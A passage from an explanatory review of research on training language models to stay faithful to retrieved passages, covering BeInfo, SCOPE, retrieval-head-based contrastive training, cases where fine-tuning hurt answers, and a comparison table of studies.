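The test also measures something other than faithfulness in the usual sense. Both passages are part of the supplied context, so an answer that accurately repeats the made-up one is faithful but wrong. The prompt does not identify the true passage, but Lee, Lin and Tan suggest that a model can use clues such as an old date or the name of a similar company. The model might instead have learned to recognise the style of made-up passages, which would not help with a genuine page that is out of date.

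### Irrelevant passages and unanswerable questions

Retrieved passages are more often irrelevant than invented. BeInfo, a training method that Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023), in *Dial BeInfo for Faithfulness*, designed for dialogue, teaches a model to pick out the relevant passage and to recognise when there is none. They used FaithDial and TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions about Wikipedia, because the replies in these datasets mostly agree with their passages. They then changed the input in two ways:

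- In answerable examples, they added four randomly chosen passages to the right one.
- They created unanswerable examples, equal to 10% of the original data, with five random passages and a fixed reply: "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?"

The training again uses the next-word loss, and the input includes an instruction to answer as accurately as possible. The researchers tested the trained models on DoQA, a dataset about subjects such as cooking and travel that was not used in training. For Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, similarity between reply and passage rose from 67.2 to 80.2 out of 100, while overlap with the human replies (BLEU) fell from 28.7 to 26.7. A model can raise its similarity score by copying the passage, so these results alone don't show that its replies were more faithful.

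A second test used 200 real conversations about hotel bookings. GPT-4 rated the replies for faithfulness from 0 to 6, and two people used the same scale to rate only the replies from the three trained versions.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, prompted | 3.55 | – |
| Flan-T5, BeInfo on public datasets | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Flan-T5, trained on hotel conversations only | 4.46 | 4.62 |
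| Flan-T5, trained on both | 4.81 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 4.63 | – |

GPT-4 rated the model trained on the public datasets 0.43 points better than the prompted model, and adding hotel conversations to the training data improved the rating much more. GPT-4 may have favoured the models trained on hotel conversations because it had written the replies they learned from. The human raters ranked the three trained versions in the same order, although individual human and GPT-4 ratings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52).

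The models also behaved differently in ways the averages don't show. Most replies rated 4 asked for clarification or said the information was missing. The model trained only on hotel conversations gave mostly such replies, so it rarely misled users but often did not help them. The version trained on both gave the fewest unfaithful replies and still answered many questions well. The published comparisons do not include a model trained on the same dialogues without the added passages, so we can't tell how much those passages contributed.

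### Learning from unfaithful responses

Like the contrastive loss that researchers tried with FaithDial, two newer methods train the model with examples of responses to avoid. The model itself generates these examples, so that they resemble mistakes it might make.

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, worked on summaries and on turning tables into sentences. Their method has three steps:

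1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model in the ordinary way on half of the training data.
2. For each input in the other half, generate an unfaithful response. At each token, choose with probability $\alpha$ from the original pre-trained model, which cannot see the input, and otherwise from the fine-tuned model.
3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the human response to the unfaithful one.

The result of the second step is fluent text that strays from the input. Let $r^+$ be the probability that the model now gives the human response, divided by the probability it gave that response after the first step, and let $r^-$ be the same ratio for the unfaithful response. The loss in the third step is then

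$$-\log \frac{(r^+)^\beta}{(r^+)^\beta + (r^-)^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.22 if the human response becomes twice as likely and the unfaithful one half as likely.

If $\alpha$ is too low, the two responses are so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. If it is too high, the unfaithful response is easy to spot and the model learns little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

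SCOPE did better than ordinary fine-tuning on most datasets. Llama-2-7B's average score from the AlignScore detector rose from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC summaries and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical ones. Llama-2-13B was an exception, as its faithfulness score on restaurant descriptions fell from 93.4 to 91.6. Five people compared descriptions of 125 tables and found SCOPE's more faithful in 50 cases, the ordinary model's in 19, and neither in 56, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The main results include no prompted model, so they don't show whether SCOPE is better than prompting.

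Nobody checked whether the human responses that SCOPE treats as preferable are faithful to the input. BBC summaries written by journalists often include facts missing from the article, as the London election summary does. The method still seems to work, presumably because the generated responses are less faithful to the input than the human ones.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, generated unfaithful responses by disabling a model's retrieval heads. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and retrieval heads are the ones that mainly copy from the context. Disabling more of them made Llama-2 models progressively less faithful, while disabling other heads at random had no significant effect. The errors caused by disabling retrieval heads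 resembled those the models normally make.

The researchers disabled 100 retrieval heads and had the model write unfaithful answers to questions with supplied documents. They then fine-tuned it on faithful and unfaithful answers together, with a marker to show which kind each one was. When the trained model answers a question, it calculates the score of each possible next token twice, once with the "faithful" marker ($s^+$) and once with the "unfaithful" marker ($s^-$), and combines them:

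$$s = (1+\alpha)\,s^+ - \alpha\,s^-.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose two tokens both score 2 with the faithful marker, but with the unfaithful marker the first scores 1 and the second scores 3. Their combined scores are 2.2 and 1.8, so the first token, which scores lower with the unfaithful marker, is now more likely.

The test used five sets of questions, each supplied with documents that contain enough information to answer them. The figures are average faithfulness scores out of 100 from the detector MiniCheck.

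| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Faithful and unfaithful answers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Faithful and unfaithful answers, with combined scores | 82.4 | 83.8 |

Training accounts for most of the gain, and combining the scores accounts for the rest. Human annotators found 87.5% of answers from the full 13B method fully supported, compared with 76.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.5% for a prompted GPT-4o. They rated the method's answers 3.8 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary fine-tuned model and 4.2 for GPT-4o.

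Huang and colleagues did not test a prompted Llama-2. The closest comparison is the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored only 52.6 when prompted, but it differs from Llama-2 in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. The researchers also created unfaithful answers by swapping names or relations, but found only marginal gains. This supports the idea that unfaithful examples should resemble the model's own mistakes.

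### When fine-tuning gave worse answers

Fine-tuning can improve a model on questions like those in its training data while making it worse on others. Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, fine-tuned three chat models on about 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved documents and an answer that was usually short, then tested them on other subjects. Another language model scored the answers against reference answers, with a maximum score of 1.

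| Type of question | Llama-3-8B, prompted | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, prompted | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Web search | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Biomedical | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Answerable only from the documents | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Requiring a long answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning helped with web-search questions, which also have short answers, but both models lost 12 points on questions that need long answers. The third model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed much the same pattern. Fine-tuning did not help the two larger models with questions about course syllabuses, film plots and technical support, where the documents matter most.

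The style of the training answers seems to explain much of the loss. Misrahi and colleagues also trained the models on longer answers that Mistral-7B had written from the same retrieved documents. On biomedical questions with the right documents supplied, Llama-3-8B scored 0.78 before training, 0.75 after training on the short answers and 0.81 after training on Mistral's. Training on Mistral's answers also made the smaller Llama-3.2-1B more faithful than the untrained version, according to an automatic check, although some of this gain may reflect a change in style.

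Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*, report an even less favourable result. They trained Llama 2 and a Mistral model on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs from three datasets, then tested them with retrieved passages. A Mistral model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Every fine-tuned version scored below the original in accuracy and completeness, except one that tied on accuracy. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35.

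The paper doesn't make clear whether the training examples included passages. If they did not, the models were trained to answer from memory but tested on answering from passages, so a decline would not be surprising. The large drop in completeness would also be consistent with training on short answers. Neither rating measures faithfulness directly, so the models may have become less helpful without more often contradicting their passages or adding information that isn't in them.

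Fine-tuning for faithfulness can also weaken other skills. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its score for following general instructions by 37.9%. The trained model wrote much shorter responses, but the score still fell considerably when the researchers compared only responses of similar length.

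Training a model to decline when it lacks the necessary information has also had mixed results. Joren and colleagues replaced some training answers with "I don't know", in one version only where the context was insufficient. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined. Training could make one Mistral model decline more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

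BeInfo's unanswerable examples use random passages that usually have nothing to do with the question, so they are much easier to recognise than Joren and colleagues' examples. Training on BeInfo's examples may therefore not prepare a model for realistic search failures, in which a passage is on the right subject but omits the answer.

### Does the training data explain the results?

Fine-tuning improved results in some studies and worsened them in others. The table sorts the main comparisons by training data and includes the earlier studies by Alghisi et al., Dziri et al. and Ghaddar et al.

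| Study | Responses used for training | Compared with prompting the same model | Compared with ordinary fine-tuning | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alghisi and colleagues | Ordinary | Mixed, depending on the type of dialogue | – | People |
| Misrahi and colleagues | Ordinary, mostly short | Better on web search, worse on long answers | – | Model |
| Barnett and colleagues | Ordinary | Worse, with one tie | – | Model |
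| Dziri and colleagues | Checked against the passage (FaithDial) | – | Better: 23% hallucinated, down from 56% | People |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | Checked against the passage (FaithDial) | Fewer additions and errors, but more recital | – | People |
| Razumovskaia and colleagues | Mostly faithful, with irrelevant passages added | Better: 3.98, up from 3.55 | – | Model |
| Lee, Lin and Tan | Based on the correct passage only | Better: 98%, up from 77% | – | Model |
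| Duong and colleagues | Pairs of human and unfaithful responses | – | Better: preferred in 40% of cases, against 15% | People |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithful and unfaithful answers | – | Better: 88% fully supported, up from 77% | People |

The type of training data predicts the direction of these results better than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning does. Training on responses that agree with the passage, or on contrasts between faithful and unfaithful responses, improved faithfulness in every case. Nearly all the mixed and negative results come from training on ordinary responses.

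The pattern is probably less clear than it looks, because the groups of studies also measured different things. Misrahi et al. and Barnett et al. mainly measured whether answers were correct or complete, while most of the studies with better data measured agreement with the passage. A model that recites its passage scores well on agreement but may score badly on correctness or completeness, as the models trained on FaithDial did on CHARP. Most of the gains also come from papers introducing a new method, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that failed. None of these studies used reinforcement learning in which the model earns rewards for its own new responses, so the pattern may not hold for that kind of training.

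Training on answers that agree with the passage does not always teach a model to rely on it. The answers in SQuAD appear word for word in their passages, yet training on them eventually reduced the model's reliance on the context. The model must also need the passage to predict the answer. Developers can test for this by measuring the loss on each training response with the passage removed. Goyal and colleagues did so and discarded the quarter of examples with the lowest loss, which kept reliance on the context from falling but lowered Alpaca-trained models' scores on standard tests.
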